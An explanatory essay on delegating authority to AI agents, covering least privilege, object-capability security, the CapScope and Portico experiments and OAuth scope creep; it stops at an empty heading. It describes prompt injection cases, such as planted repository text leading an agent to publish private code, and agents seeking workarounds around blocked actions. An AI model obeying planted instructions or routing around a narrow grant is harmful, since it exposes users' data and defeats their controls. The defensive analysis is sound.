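# Choosing how finely to delegate authority to AI agents

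## What does it mean to delegate authority in large or small pieces?

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that works on a task by choosing and making tool calls. A tool call is one request to read, change or send something outside the model, such as opening a file or posting a message. The model writes the request in a set format, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model uses the result, returned as text, to choose its next call. Someone who asks an agent to repair a program therefore sets a goal and leaves the steps to the agent. Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that much of the difficulty of controlling agents comes from leaving them this choice, because two routes to the same goal can access different data and have different effects, and permission for one route does not necessarily cover the other.

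The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. (Security engineers use the word for any entity that can hold authority, so in their papers the agent is often a principal too.) A grant is a decision that gives the agent authority over stated operations and resources, such as reading the files in one folder. To use a grant, the agent normally needs a credential, such as a token, a string of characters that a service accepts as proof of permission. What the agent can do may differ from what it was granted. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, use "effective authority" for everything an agent can cause to happen through any credential or tool server in its reach, and warn that credentials inside tools can make this larger than anyone intended.

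Anyone who deploys an agent must decide how much authority to give it in a single grant. This amount is called the grain of the grant. For example, an employer could give an agent full access to an employee's account for a year, or only let it send one email to one address.

### One repository, forty tools

An example from Parkinson and colleagues shows how much more authority an agent can be granted than its job needs. GitHub is a website where programmers keep code in repositories and file "issues", which are bug reports and requests. A coding assistant uses GitHub through the GitHub MCP server, a program that offers GitHub's functions as tools. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The user asks the assistant to summarise the open issues of one repository.

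Suppose the user supplies a "classic" personal access token with the "repo" scope. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, that scope grants full access to public and private repositories, including read and write access to code, though deleting a repository requires a separate scope. With this token, the assistant can use some 40 tools on any repository open to the user, and 16 of those tools can make changes. The job needs only two read-only tools on one repository. Judging by the tool list that GitHub (2026) published with the server, these would be `list_issues`, which returns a repository's issues, and `issue_read`, which fetches a single issue or its comments. The list gives "repo" as the required scope for both, although neither can change anything.

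A token limited to those two tools would be enough for the summary but not for the next request, when the user asks the assistant to fix a failing build (the automated process that compiles and tests the code). That fix requires writing to the repository, and the task after it may involve a different repository.

### Three grains

A blanket mandate is a grant of authority that covers a whole role or account until someone withdraws it. GitHub's classic personal access token is an example. When GitHub (2022) introduced a finer kind of token, it noted that the classic kind can access every repository and organisation the user can, and that such tokens "are allowed to live forever".

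A session scope covers one session or task and expires when it ends. GitHub has a near equivalent for "GitHub Apps", which are integrations that hold their own permissions. An app can request a one-hour token limited to specific repositories and permissions. The match is imperfect because the token expires after a fixed time, not when the task ends. An agent that finishes a summary in five minutes keeps its access for another 55, and one that takes two hours to make a repair needs a second token.

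A per-action ticket covers one specified action and works once. Some products let the user choose how broad an approval to give when the agent asks for one. *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI's account of how it runs its own coding agent, describes users approving an action once or approving that type of action for the whole session.

| | Blanket mandate | Session scope | Per-action ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
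| Form it could take | Classic token with "repo" scope | App token for one repository | Approval of one tool call |
| Operations | About 40 tools, 16 able to write | Reading issues | One call of `list_issues` or `issue_read` |
| Repositories | All that the user can reach | One | One |
| End of the grant | When someone withdraws it | End of the session, or one hour | After one use |
| Next task: fixing the build | Already covered | New grant to read and write code | A ticket for each read and each write |

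If the repository has thirty open issues and the assistant opens every one, the approach in the right-hand column requires one ticket for the list and at least thirty more for the issues. With the approach in the left-hand column, nobody has to make any further decisions for this task or later ones.

### The dimensions of a grant

Many real grants fall between these three because a grant can be narrow in one respect and broad in another. The most familiar respects are the operations a grant allows and the resources it covers, and Parkinson and colleagues define a permission as a pair of the two. GitHub's MCP server lets a user enable individual tools or run the whole server in read-only mode. Someone who enables only `list_issues` and `issue_read` but keeps the classic token has narrowed the operations but left every repository accessible. The token can also still write, even though the server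 no longer offers a tool that does.

The finer tokens have the opposite gap. As GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* sets out, a user can tie a fine-grained token to chosen repositories and to specific permissions, and can also give it an infinite lifetime unless the organisation's policy forbids that. The result is a grant that is small in operations and resources and unlimited in time. (It is also a little larger than it looks, since every such token can read all public repositories on GitHub.)

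Authority can also be divided by argument values, the details an agent fills in when it calls a tool, such as the name of a repository. The tool `issue_write` creates a new issue or changes an existing one depending on one argument, so permission granted by tool name alone cannot allow creating issues while forbidding changes to existing ones. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues for limits at about this level, such as read-only access to particular rows of a dataset. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) also includes arguments in its description of a tool call, along with the operation, the target, the delegated scope, the session, and the chain of people and agents behind the request.

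Limiting how long a grant lasts is different from limiting how many times it can be used. A grant that lasts an hour permits any number of calls within that hour. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a disclosure can happen in seconds, so a time limit bounds the agent's exposure but not the harm. A one-use limit prevents repetition, but one use may be enough to send a confidential file to the wrong person.

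Which agent holds the grant also matters. If an agent hands parts of a task to other agents along with its own token, each of them gets all of its authority. It can instead pass on a narrower version of its authority, which is called attenuation. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) defines one form of delegation in which the recipient may use only a subset of the delegator's actions or resources, and another in which the authority applies only under stated conditions, such as in a particular region. *Intelligent AI Delegation* also proposes restricting which permissions an agent may pass on at all, because an agent that is competent at a task may still be a poor judge of other agents' trustworthiness.

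There is usually a ceiling on the total authority an agent can obtain, whatever it asks for. On GitHub, the user's own access acts as a ceiling, because a token cannot grant more access than its owner has. This offers real protection when the user is an employee with access to two repositories, but it hardly limits an agent acting for an administrator.

### Two things that resemble grain

How much authority an agent has is separate from how often it must ask permission, though people often confuse the two. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a separate setting for each in Codex, its coding agent. The sandbox determines what the agent is technically able to do, and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. Two of the available configurations never ask the user anything, but one only lets the agent read files, while the other has no sandbox at all.

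Decisions about individual actions can also come from a permission checker, a program that approves or blocks tool calls in a person's place. Codex users, for example, can route eligible requests to a second agent that reviews them. With a permission checker, an organisation could issue thousands of per-action tickets a day without a person seeing any of them.

People also mistake detailed instructions for small authority. A user might ask for a summary of the issues in a table, newest first, with nothing in the repository changed. That request is precise, but with the classic token the assistant still has 16 tools that can write. Zhou and Zhang make a related distinction when they note that the tools within an agent's reach show what it can invoke, while authorisation governs what it may do. A scope statement is a sentence in the request that specifies which objects the agent may act on.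 It makes the principal's wishes clear, and the agent may well follow it, but nothing stops a call that departs from it unless some mechanism outside the model enforces it. "Improve this repository" is a very vague request, yet an agent whose only credential is a read-only token cannot change any code there.

### Least privilege and prompt injection

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) makes the classic argument for small grants. Under its principle of least privilege, every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it also reduces interactions among privileged programs and leaves fewer programs to audit after a suspected misuse.

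Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and one of them, psychological acceptability, can weigh against fine-grained permissions. They observed that users will make errors if they have to translate their idea of what needs protecting into a very different specification language. A form with forty permissions invites such errors. In practice, people often choose the easier, broad grant. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (scripts that run automatically when code changes), of which 99.8% held more privilege than they needed.

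Prompt injection makes the principle more urgent for agents. In a prompt injection, text that an agent reads steers it away from its user's request. A language model receives the user's instructions and the documents it is working on as text in the same context, and it has no fully reliable way to tell an instruction it should follow from a passage it should summarise. GitHub (2025) lists project descriptions, issues and comments in public repositories among the places where strangers can plant instructions for an agent. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported case in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents.

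Surapani and colleagues describe injection as untrusted content borrowing the user's authority. On that view, the harm depends heavily on how much authority is available to borrow. If the assistant's token had allowed only read access to a single repository, a planted instruction might still have led it to write a misleading summary, but it could not have fetched the private code. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that such a token would have prevented the attack. They also cite evidence that excess authority can matter without an attacker: in tests across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privileges than the task required over 30% of the time.

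Giving an agent more authority than its task needs is an over-grant, and giving it less is an under-grant. The classic token is an over-grant for the summary, and a read-only token is an under-grant for the build. Parkinson and colleagues treat authority as something that has to change as the work does, and they propose penalizing the agent for as long as it holds extra authority. It would therefore be a mistake to consider only which grant is smallest.

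### What to compare

Blanket mandates and tickets require different amounts of human attention. A person grants a blanket mandate once, before anyone knows what tasks will come. With tickets, a person makes each decision close to the time of the action, when the details are visible. But a single summary can require dozens of these decisions, and the person may stop reading the requests after approving the first twenty.

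How the agent behaves at a boundary also matters. Tighter grants produce more refusals, and some of these will be false blocks, which stop legitimate actions. An agent that cannot write to the repository might report this and wait. It might also attempt a workaround, reaching the blocked goal by a route the principal did not authorise, such as using another credential on the user's machine. If workarounds are common, a narrow grant provides less safety than it appears to.

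Finally, misses are actions that went beyond what the principal authorised or wanted and that nothing stopped. How finely authority was delegated affects the evidence available for working out what went wrong. Suppose private code turns up in a public repository. Under the classic token, the only grant to examine may be one the user made months earlier for an unrelated purpose. Under per-action tickets, there should be a record of the call and of who or what approved it, though the approval alone does not explain why the agent made the request.

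## What does object-capability security teach about dividing authority?

Narrow grants seem to require more decisions than broad ones. The issue summary, for example, needed either one broad token or some thirty tickets. Researchers in object-capability security, a school of computer security with roots in the 1960s, argue that much of this extra work comes from how ordinary systems refer to things. Most operating systems let a program refer to any file by name, then decide separately whether the program may open it. In an object-capability system, a program can refer to a file only through something that also carries permission to use it, so telling the program which file to work on also authorises it to use that file.

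### References that carry permission

A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and permits its use. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) takes its model from a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn on computers that run many people's programs at once. In that design, the supervisor (the core of the operating system) keeps a list of capabilities for each computation. Each capability points to one object, such as a stretch of memory, and specifies what the computation may do with it. A program uses a capability by giving its position in the list, but it cannot add an entry for an object that someone else controls.

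*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a doctoral dissertation, applies the idea to individual objects inside a program. A reference there inseparably combines the designation of an object, permission to access it and the means of access. This works only in a programming language that stops code from inventing references. C++ does not, because a programmer can turn an arbitrary number into a pointer and access whatever is at that address.

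The usual alternative is ambient authority, under which a program can act on a resource just by naming it, because the program's authority applies to any name it uses.

Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that make the same copy of a file and take about the same amount of typing. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the shell (the program that reads typed commands) passes `cp` two strings of text. `cp` has to look up the names and open the files itself, and since the user could have typed any names, it needs the power to open every file the user can. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes `cat` two open connections to them. `cat` could do its job with no other authority, although Unix gives it the user's full authority.

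The GitHub assistant resembles `cp`. It passes a repository's name as an argument, and the server uses the token to open that repository. A tool that accepts any repository name needs a token that covers every repository someone might name, so part of the over-grant comes from the tool's design rather than the user's carelessness.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* presents the standard case against ambient authority. It describes events from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX, and users could name a file to receive its optional debugging output. The staff also wanted the compiler to record statistics in a file in SYSX, so they gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in that directory.

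The billing records were also in SYSX, in a file named BILL. A user learned the name and supplied it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open BILL because the compiler held the licence, and the debugging text overwrote the billing records.

No component had malfunctioned. Hardy says the loss occurred because the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and could not specify which one to use for a given write. He then considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse all names in SYSX, but some users had good reason to write there. It could refuse only BILL, but then someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to apply, but soon found applications that needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote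 down the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

With capabilities, the compiler would write statistics using its own capability for the statistics file, and write debugging output using a capability passed to it by the user. A user without access to BILL would have no capability for that file to pass, so typing its name would have no effect.

The same failure can happen when the GitHub assistant holds the classic token. Suppose a stranger's issue contains a prompt injection that names one of the user's private repositories, and the assistant passes that name to a tool. GitHub checks the token, finds that the user may read that repository, and returns a file from it, even though the stranger chose the repository. If the assistant had held only a capability for the issues of the one public repository, none of its tools could have used that name to reach the private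 repository.

A language model is harder to protect than Hardy's compiler in one respect. A programmer could specify which capability the compiler should use for each output, but an agent chooses its tool calls after reading the user's request and the stranger's issue together. If its task requires both reading private code and posting in public, text planted in the issue may lead it to post the private code. Capabilities limit what the agent can access, but it may still use access it properly holds to follow the wrong person's instructions.

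Coarse grants can also bring back the original problem. In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a standards group, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues consider someone who receives permission to query several resources in a single delegation. Each request must then state separately which resource it concerns, and the same separation of designation from permission caused the compiler's error. They recommend that the holder first derive a capability for the single resource and send the request with that. This argument for small grants does not depend on limiting damage. When a grant covers many objects, something has to select one by name, and anyone who can influence the name can influence which object the authority is used on.

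### Passing authority on, narrowing it and taking it back

Suppose that Alice, a coordinating program, holds a capability for a repository and needs a helper program, Bob, to read the repository's issues. The simplest way to delegate is for Alice to send Bob her capability in a message. This grants too much authority, because Bob can then do everything to the repository that Alice can, indefinitely.

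Alice attenuates her authority by writing a small forwarding program. It passes requests to list or read issues on to the repository and refuses all others. She gives Bob a capability for the forwarder and keeps the one for the repository. Bob cannot bypass the forwarder because he has no other reference that leads to the repository. Alice can do this without an administrator defining a new role, even if the repository has no read-only mode.

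Bob can likewise let a third program, Dave, check issue 12 by making a second forwarder that answers only requests for that issue. Dave's request goes through Bob's forwarder and then Alice's, and either forwarder can refuse it. Each forwarder can pass on some or all of the authority it receives, but no more.

To be able to revoke access, Alice adds a switch to her forwarder. The forwarder checks a variable before it passes on any request, and only Alice holds the capability that changes the variable. When she turns the switch off, Bob's requests fail, and so do Dave's, because they travel through the same forwarder. If she has given another helper a separate forwarder with its own switch, that helper keeps its access. Miller calls this arrangement the caretaker and credits it to work by Redell in 1974.

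Critics still said capabilities could not be revoked long after Redell's work, and *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) lists this belief among three common misconceptions. Miller explains that the critics looked only at direct permissions. Bob never had permission to reach the repository, and he keeps his permission to reach the forwarder, so by that measure Alice has withdrawn nothing. However, the caretaker cannot recall an issue that Bob has already read. It also fails if the repository ever replies with a direct reference to itself, which Bob could then use instead. For that case Miller describes a "membrane", which puts a forwarder around every reference that passes in either direction and uses one switch to turn them all off.

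Bucci and colleagues add that delegation should preserve responsibility. They contrast it with impersonation, such as giving a friend one's personal entry code for a night club. The owner cannot cancel the friend's access without changing their own code, and the club cannot tell which of them came in. An agent that uses its user's own token creates the same two problems. If Alice delegates to Bob and Bob delegates to Dave, with a separate grant at each step, Alice can trace a misuse to what she gave Bob, and Bob can trace it to what he gave Dave.

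They also object to forbidding re-delegation, an objection relevant to the proposal in *Intelligent AI Delegation* to restrict the permissions an agent may pass on. If Bob cannot delegate to Dave, he can share his credential or carry out Dave's requests himself. Either way, the log shows only Bob. Bucci and colleagues expect AI agents to share credentials more readily than people do, because the threat of punishment is unlikely to deter them. The argument is strong against a rule with no technical enforcement, but weaker where the surrounding software prevents the agent from accessing any credentials. Even then, Bob can carry out Dave's requests wherever the two can exchange messages.

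Capabilities have a weak point once they leave a single machine, because across a network a capability is usually a secret, such as a random string, that works for whoever presents it. Many OAuth tokens work this way. Bucci and colleagues doubt that a language model can keep such a secret from someone who asks for it cleverly enough. One proposal in their draft is to withhold the secrets from the agent and have an ordinary program use them on its behalf.

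### Permission and authority

Miller distinguishes permission, the right to invoke an object directly, from authority, the ability to cause effects on it, whether directly or through others. In his example, Alice has permission to write to a Unix password file and Bob does not, but Bob has permission to send messages to Alice. If Alice writes whatever Bob asks her to, Bob has the authority to write to the file without having permission. Miller says that Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege could mean least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous.

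The distinction between permission and authority matters when someone judges how small a grant is. Suppose the assistant may only post comments in a repository, but an automated workflow there edits code whenever a comment contains a request to do so. The assistant's authority then extends to the code, even though its permission covers only comments.

Authority is hard to work out in advance because it depends on how every program along the way will behave. Miller's solution is to calculate a set that errs on the large side. Let EA be the authority that programs will in fact come to have. Anyone who assumes that each program does everything its permissions allow can derive a larger set, TA, from the diagram of permissions alone. Taking the known code of a few trusted programs into account, such as Alice's forwarder, gives a set BA that lies between them:

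EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

If "Bob can write to the password file" is absent from BA, it must also be absent from EA, so the arrangement is safe in that respect. If it is present in BA, Bob may or may not be able to do it. Because a language model is harder to reason about than a ten-line forwarder, it seems sensible to assume that an agent may do anything its permissions allow, and to put the precise limits in ordinary code around it.

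Good practice can make a system harder to investigate. Miller and Shapiro discuss a proposal to give security officers a list of everyone with permission to access a compromised object. Bob would not appear on it, since he reaches the repository through Alice's forwarder. An officer who relied on the list would miss him precisely because Alice had been careful. (Horton, a protocol for tracking responsibility between programs that delegate in this way, addresses part of the problem.)

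### A file dialog that grants access

The powerbox is the clearest example of a narrow grant of authority that requires no extra work from the user. It is a file dialog run by the trusted desktop, not by the application. When the user picks a file, the desktop passes the application a capability for that file. The user has to choose a file to work on anyway, so no separate permission prompt is needed.

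Miller describes two systems built on this principle. CapDesk is a desktop for applications written in E, a capability-secure programming language. Polaris gives ordinary programs such as Excel similar protection by running each one in a separate user account with little authority. When a user named Doug double-clicks `calc.xls`, drags it onto Excel or selects it in the file dialog, he gives Excel's account the right to edit that one file. His colleague Barb runs Excel conventionally, so a malicious macro in her spreadsheet could delete all her documents. Miller reports that Polaris users regularly run with macros enabled.

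CapDesk still needs all of Doug's authority to hand out parts of it, so a flaw in CapDesk would expose everything he has. Authority isn't divided within Excel either, so a faulty square-root routine could overwrite the spreadsheet. Miller argues for applying least authority at several levels (between people, between applications, and between parts of one application) because each level further limits what a single fault can affect.

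A powerbox would work well at the start of an agent's task. The user could choose a repository from a list to say which issues to summarise, and that choice could also grant read access to those issues. It fits the failing build less well, because the assistant must find out which files cause the failure, and the user cannot select files that nobody has identified yet. Bucci and colleagues similarly observe that nobody can know in advance which permissions an agent may need for a task. Someone or something has to authorise the objects the agent turns out to need as it works.

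### CapScope: separate authority for each agent

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) applies several of these ideas to coding agents. Its system, CapScope, works in the harness, the software that carries out a model's tool calls. In the paper's team of agents, an orchestrator coordinates the repair of a program, a runner executes the tests, a patcher edits the code and a verifier reruns the tests.

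A capability in CapScope is a pair, Cap[e, φ]. The effect type e is reading, writing or command execution. The predicate φ accepts or rejects the arguments of a call, for instance by checking that a path lies inside the folder `src/`. The harness keeps a separate store of capabilities for each agent, outside the text that the model reads. Three rules govern the stores.

Mint is the only rule that creates authority. Before any agent opens a file, a language model receives the user's request and the project's file names, but not the files' contents, and proposes the permissions the task will need. Ordinary code checks the proposal and turns it into a fixed set D, which limits authority for the whole task. Text that an agent reads later cannot enlarge D. A deployment may let the user approve an additional capability, which counts as a new mint, but the experiment disabled this option.

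Derive narrows authority when one agent delegates to another. The harness grants a requested capability c′ if the ceiling D contains some c such that c′ ⪯ c, and drops it otherwise. The relation c′ ⪯ c means that the two have the same effect type and that c accepts every argument c′ accepts. Permission to write to `src/` therefore covers a request to write to `src/parser.py`, but not the reverse.

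Under Invoke, each tool call runs only when the calling agent's store Σ contains a Cap[e, φ] whose effect type e matches the tool and whose predicate φ accepts the arguments. Otherwise the harness blocks the call and returns a refusal to the model.

Bouras and colleagues illustrate the rules with a team repairing a login module. The ceiling allows reading the project, writing to `src/` and running two checking tools. The runner receives only the right to read the tests and run one of the tools. An attacker has planted an official-looking note in the test output, asking the reader to replace a signing key in a file under `src/`. A conventional list of forbidden actions doesn't include such an ordinary edit. A policy written for this task but shared by the whole team also has to allow it, since the patcher must be able to write to `src/`. Under CapScope, the runner reads the note but has no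 capability to write anything.

The experiment covered five small Python repairs. The researchers planted an instruction in one of five places, such as a README file, a comment in the source code or the output of the tests. They ran each combination of repair and place three times under each of four sets of rules, for a total of 300 runs, all using qwen3.5-flash. The planted instructions asked for plausible actions that the repair did not need, and the researchers checked the disk afterwards for traces of those actions.

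| Rules | Planted action carried out | Repair completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fall from 33 to 3 is the most informative result for choosing how finely to delegate authority. Both systems limited authority to the task before any agent read the planted text, and both completed 68 repairs. CapScope also divided the task's authority among the agents. Under CapScope, the model still proposed the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs, but because of the narrower grants, the agent proposing it usually lacked the authority to carry it out.

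All three remaining attacks came through AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that the harness loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues identify two ways attacks still succeed. Sometimes a grant is wider than the subtask needs, covering a whole directory when one file would do. Other times the planted text influences how the orchestrator describes a subtask, and the harness then grants the capability the attacker wanted because that capability is within the ceiling.

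Two of the seven repairs failed because the preflight step had not granted the right to edit the source. In two more, the runner worked out the correct edit but the workflow never passed it to an agent that could make it. The other three ran out of time, although their tests passed. The added time was a bigger drawback overall than the failed repairs, with the mean time more than double that under ambient authority. Much of the increase may come from agents trying again after a refusal, since the model proposed the planted action repeatedly in 27 of the 34 runs where it proposed it at all.

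Bouras and colleagues describe CapScope as a reference monitor (a program that checks every request against a policy) rather than an object-capability system. The model still names files with strings, and the harness looks up whether the agent may use them. Naming a file therefore remains separate from having permission to use it, and a patcher that may write anywhere in `src/` could still be a confused deputy within that folder. CapScope also does not keep information confidential, because permitted search commands can look outside an agent's reading scope. A permitted test command can run any code in the project, so a sandbox is still necessary. The evaluation covered only five small repairs with one model, which is limited evidence for predicting how often the ceiling would be wrong in a large project.

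### Portico: authority that ends with a subgoal

CapScope fixes an agent's authority when the agent starts. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses authority that an agent needs for only part of its work but keeps afterwards. Its system, Portico, revokes that authority when the subgoal that justified it closes.

In the main example, an agent has to carry a timeout setting from `src/api.py` into `src/serialization.py`. It begins with access to the API file, its test and the testing tool. When it asks for the serialization file, Portico checks that a contract written before the task started allows the extension, then issues opaque handles for reading and writing the file that work only for this grant. Once the tests pass, Portico removes the handles from the agent's tools and rejects any later attempt to use them. The file's name may remain in the conversation, but it no longer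 gives access. Only trusted events, such as a test that Portico itself launched, can close a grant, so the agent's own statement that it has finished does not count.

Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that issued the same grants at the same moments but never revoked them. Both versions completed all 10 tasks. When the agent later tried to read the temporary file again, Portico rejected all 10 attempts and the other version allowed all 10. This difference follows almost directly from the design, because the other version could not revoke grants. The result shows that the mechanism works and that revoking the grants did not harm these tasks. The experiment does not measure how often agents try to reuse old authority unprompted.

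A further comparison tested whether showing an agent fewer options reduces its forbidden attempts. Two versions applied the same rules to every action, but one showed the agent a broader range of possible requests. Over 20 runs each, the broader display led to 84 blocked proposals and Portico's narrower one to 67. Neither version let a forbidden action through. A smaller check on other tasks found the opposite, with 39 blocked proposals for the broader display and 48 for Portico, so the evidence does not establish that hiding options reduces forbidden attempts.

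In Portico's tests on ordinary coding tasks, starting with narrow authority reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. With only the initial grant, it completed 21% of a set of tasks that often required neighbouring files. Allowing it to request extensions raised this to 87%. A fixed list of permitted tools, broader from the outset, reached 97%, but in 8% of those runs the agent went outside the task's scope, which it never did under Portico. Revoking grants also reduced completion in tests on real software projects, where Portico completed 31 of 42 runs and a version that kept its grants for the whole task completed all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that closed a grant too early or gave no trusted way to reopen it, and to agents that did not ask for a new one.

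## Why do OAuth permissions grow broader than the work requires?

CapScope and Portico are research systems. In everyday use, agents usually reach email, files and code through OAuth 2.0, a 2012 standard (RFC 6749) that lets one application act in a person's account on another service. The service provider writes a list of permissions, called scopes, such as GitHub's "repo". The application asks for scopes from this list, the user approves them on a web page, and the application receives a token to present with each later request.

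Without OAuth, an application that reads someone's calendar would need that person's password, which is about as broad as a grant can be. But applications tend to collect more OAuth scopes than their work needs and then keep them, a pattern known as scope creep.

### The life of one token

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a report in a company's online file store, which the agent reaches through an MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out what happens next:

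1. The agent's software, called the client, sends a request without a token. The MCP server rejects it with error 401 and can name the scope that the client needs, here `files:read`.
2. The client finds the authorization server, the system that issues tokens for this file store, and opens its page in the user's browser. The request states the scope and the MCP server where the client will use the token.
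3. The user approves. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a temporary code.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token and sometimes also a refresh token.
5. The client attaches the access token to every request it makes to the MCP server.

The user makes a decision only in the third step. Access tokens usually expire soon, but a client with a refresh token can exchange it for a new access token without involving the user. An agent may therefore still be reading files months after the user approved access once. The authorization server decides whether to issue a refresh token, and under the protocol, clients should not assume they will get one.

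Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond OAuth* that a server receiving an access token cannot tell one permitted action from another. If `files:read` covers the whole file store, a request for the payroll file looks as legitimate as a request for the report.

Now the user asks the agent to save its summary beside the report. The token does not cover writing, so the server returns a 403 error that lists `files:write` as the required scope. The client sends the user back to the authorization server to approve a larger set of scopes. This is incremental consent, known in the protocol as step-up authorization. The agent needed only to read one file and create another, but the new token gives it standing permission to read and write files wherever those scopes apply.

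### The provider writes the menu

A developer can only request scopes that the provider has defined. Sharma and colleagues describe a user who wants an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The bank can ask the user whether the agent may make transfers, but the scope doesn't specify the amount or the recipient, so the same permission would also let the agent send $1,000 to someone else.

The bank could add a scope for transfers of up to $500. Sharma and colleagues argue that this approach soon breaks down, because the bank would need scopes for many combinations of amounts and recipients. Some values do not even exist when the user gives consent. If the task is to transfer a quarter of the balance of another account, nobody knows the amount until the agent has looked up the balance. (RFC 9396, an extension to OAuth, lets a request include details such as an amount.)

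Even simple reading tasks can require a broad scope. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analysed Google's lists of the scopes that authorise each of its 23,852 API methods, the individual operations that a program can request. Listing a user's Google Analytics account summaries takes one method, but the read-only scope that allows it covers 73. To read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, a developer can choose a scope that covers 286 methods, including some that write data, or a read-only scope that covers 565 methods across 27 services. Each covers methods that the other doesn't, and Google offers no smaller scope that allows the task.

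*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan et al., 2022) describes how the access requested by Travis CI and CircleCI, two services that build and test code automatically, depended on where the code was hosted. On Bitbucket and GitLab, two of GitHub's competitors, they asked for read-only access to the code. On GitHub, they could only request a token with the "repo" scope, which includes write access. The same companies were doing the same work, so the extra authority came from the limited scopes GitHub offered.

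### Developers ask ahead

Developers also request broad scopes when narrower ones exist, because one large request at installation avoids later consent pages. Each of those pages would interrupt the user, and a feature would fail if the user refused. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists "bundling unrelated privileges to preempt future prompts" as a common mistake. However, it recommends that servers ask for the scopes an operation needs "along with related scopes that commonly work together", which also saves prompts by granting authority early and leaves each developer to decide which scopes count as related.

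General-purpose agents add to the problem because they connect to servers their developers have never seen. If a server's first refusal doesn't name a scope, then under the protocol the client should request every scope in the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only the scopes needed for basic functions. If the server's developer publishes the full catalogue instead, every client that follows the rule will request all of it.

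The best evidence on which permissions developers request comes from *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026), a study of third-party apps for Microsoft 365. Microsoft distinguishes three kinds of permission. A delegated permission lets an app act for a signed-in user, within that user's access. An application permission needs no signed-in user and can cover the whole organisation. A resource-specific permission covers one team or chat.

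Microsoft's marketplace listed 8,232 add-ins but did not publish their full permissions, so Longo and colleagues created a test organisation and wrote a program that tried to install the add-ins and record the permissions each received. This worked for 432 of them. The researchers then added apps from Microsoft's Teams and SharePoint stores and from their own university, and removed duplicates and unclear matches. This left 1,069 apps with a description and a list of permissions.

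They sorted the apps into 24 topics according to their descriptions, then used three statistical methods to find apps whose permissions were unusual for their topic. All three methods flagged the same 139 apps, or 13%. To show which permissions were responsible, the researchers gave each one a "surprise score". If a fraction p of the N apps in a topic request a permission, an app that requests it receives the score

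S = log(1/p) / log N

In a topic with 60 apps, a permission that half of them request scores 0.17, and one that only one app requests scores 1. The project management app monday.com scored 1 for permission to read and change the authentication methods of everyone in the organisation, including their phone numbers and authenticator settings. Officely, a desk-booking app, scored 1 for permission to delete any chat message in the organisation.

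The 13% figure does not measure how many apps ask for too much. One flagged app, TeamOrgChart, had too few permissions to draw the charts it advertised. Two others were flagged for using only resource-specific permissions, which are the safest choice but rare. The researchers examined eight flagged apps by hand and concluded that six had excessive or hard-to-justify permissions, but their notes on the individual apps support that description for only four.

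The method also fails to flag excessive permissions that are common within a topic. HubSpot and Applauz, which the study classed as notification apps, request permission to read Teams conversations, but they ranked among the least unusual apps because many others in the topic do the same. Longo and colleagues also studied only the permissions that apps requested, so they could not tell which ones the apps used.

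Comparing similar apps reveals more about developers' choices. Almost 40% of the AI translation apps requested a single permission, while others with similar functions requested between 10 and 20. There were only 19 translation apps, and some may have had extra features. Still, their developers all chose from the same list of Microsoft permissions, so the list cannot explain the difference.

### One approval covers the whole request

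In the bank transfer that Sharma and colleagues describe, the user must approve the permission or abandon the task. This choice becomes harder when a request bundles many scopes. Longo and colleagues discuss Vacation Tracker, an app for managing paid leave that requests 13 permissions. One lets it change calendar events for every user in the organisation, and another lets it change mailbox settings. Someone who only wants to know who is on holiday has to judge all 13 before installing the app.

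People may not see the list of permissions an app requests. Longo and colleagues installed the Wikipedia app through Word, Teams and Microsoft's marketplace, and only Teams showed any information about the app's permissions. OAuth lets an authorization server grant fewer scopes than a client requested, but this helps only if someone has decided which to leave out.

In mid-2025, Microsoft changed its recommended security settings so that an administrator must approve third-party apps. Users at the researchers' university could no longer install new apps themselves. Administrators are more likely than users to recognise a dangerous permission, but they know less about the task that prompted the request. They also have to judge apps for the whole organisation, often with incomplete information about what each app will receive.

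### Unused authority causes no errors

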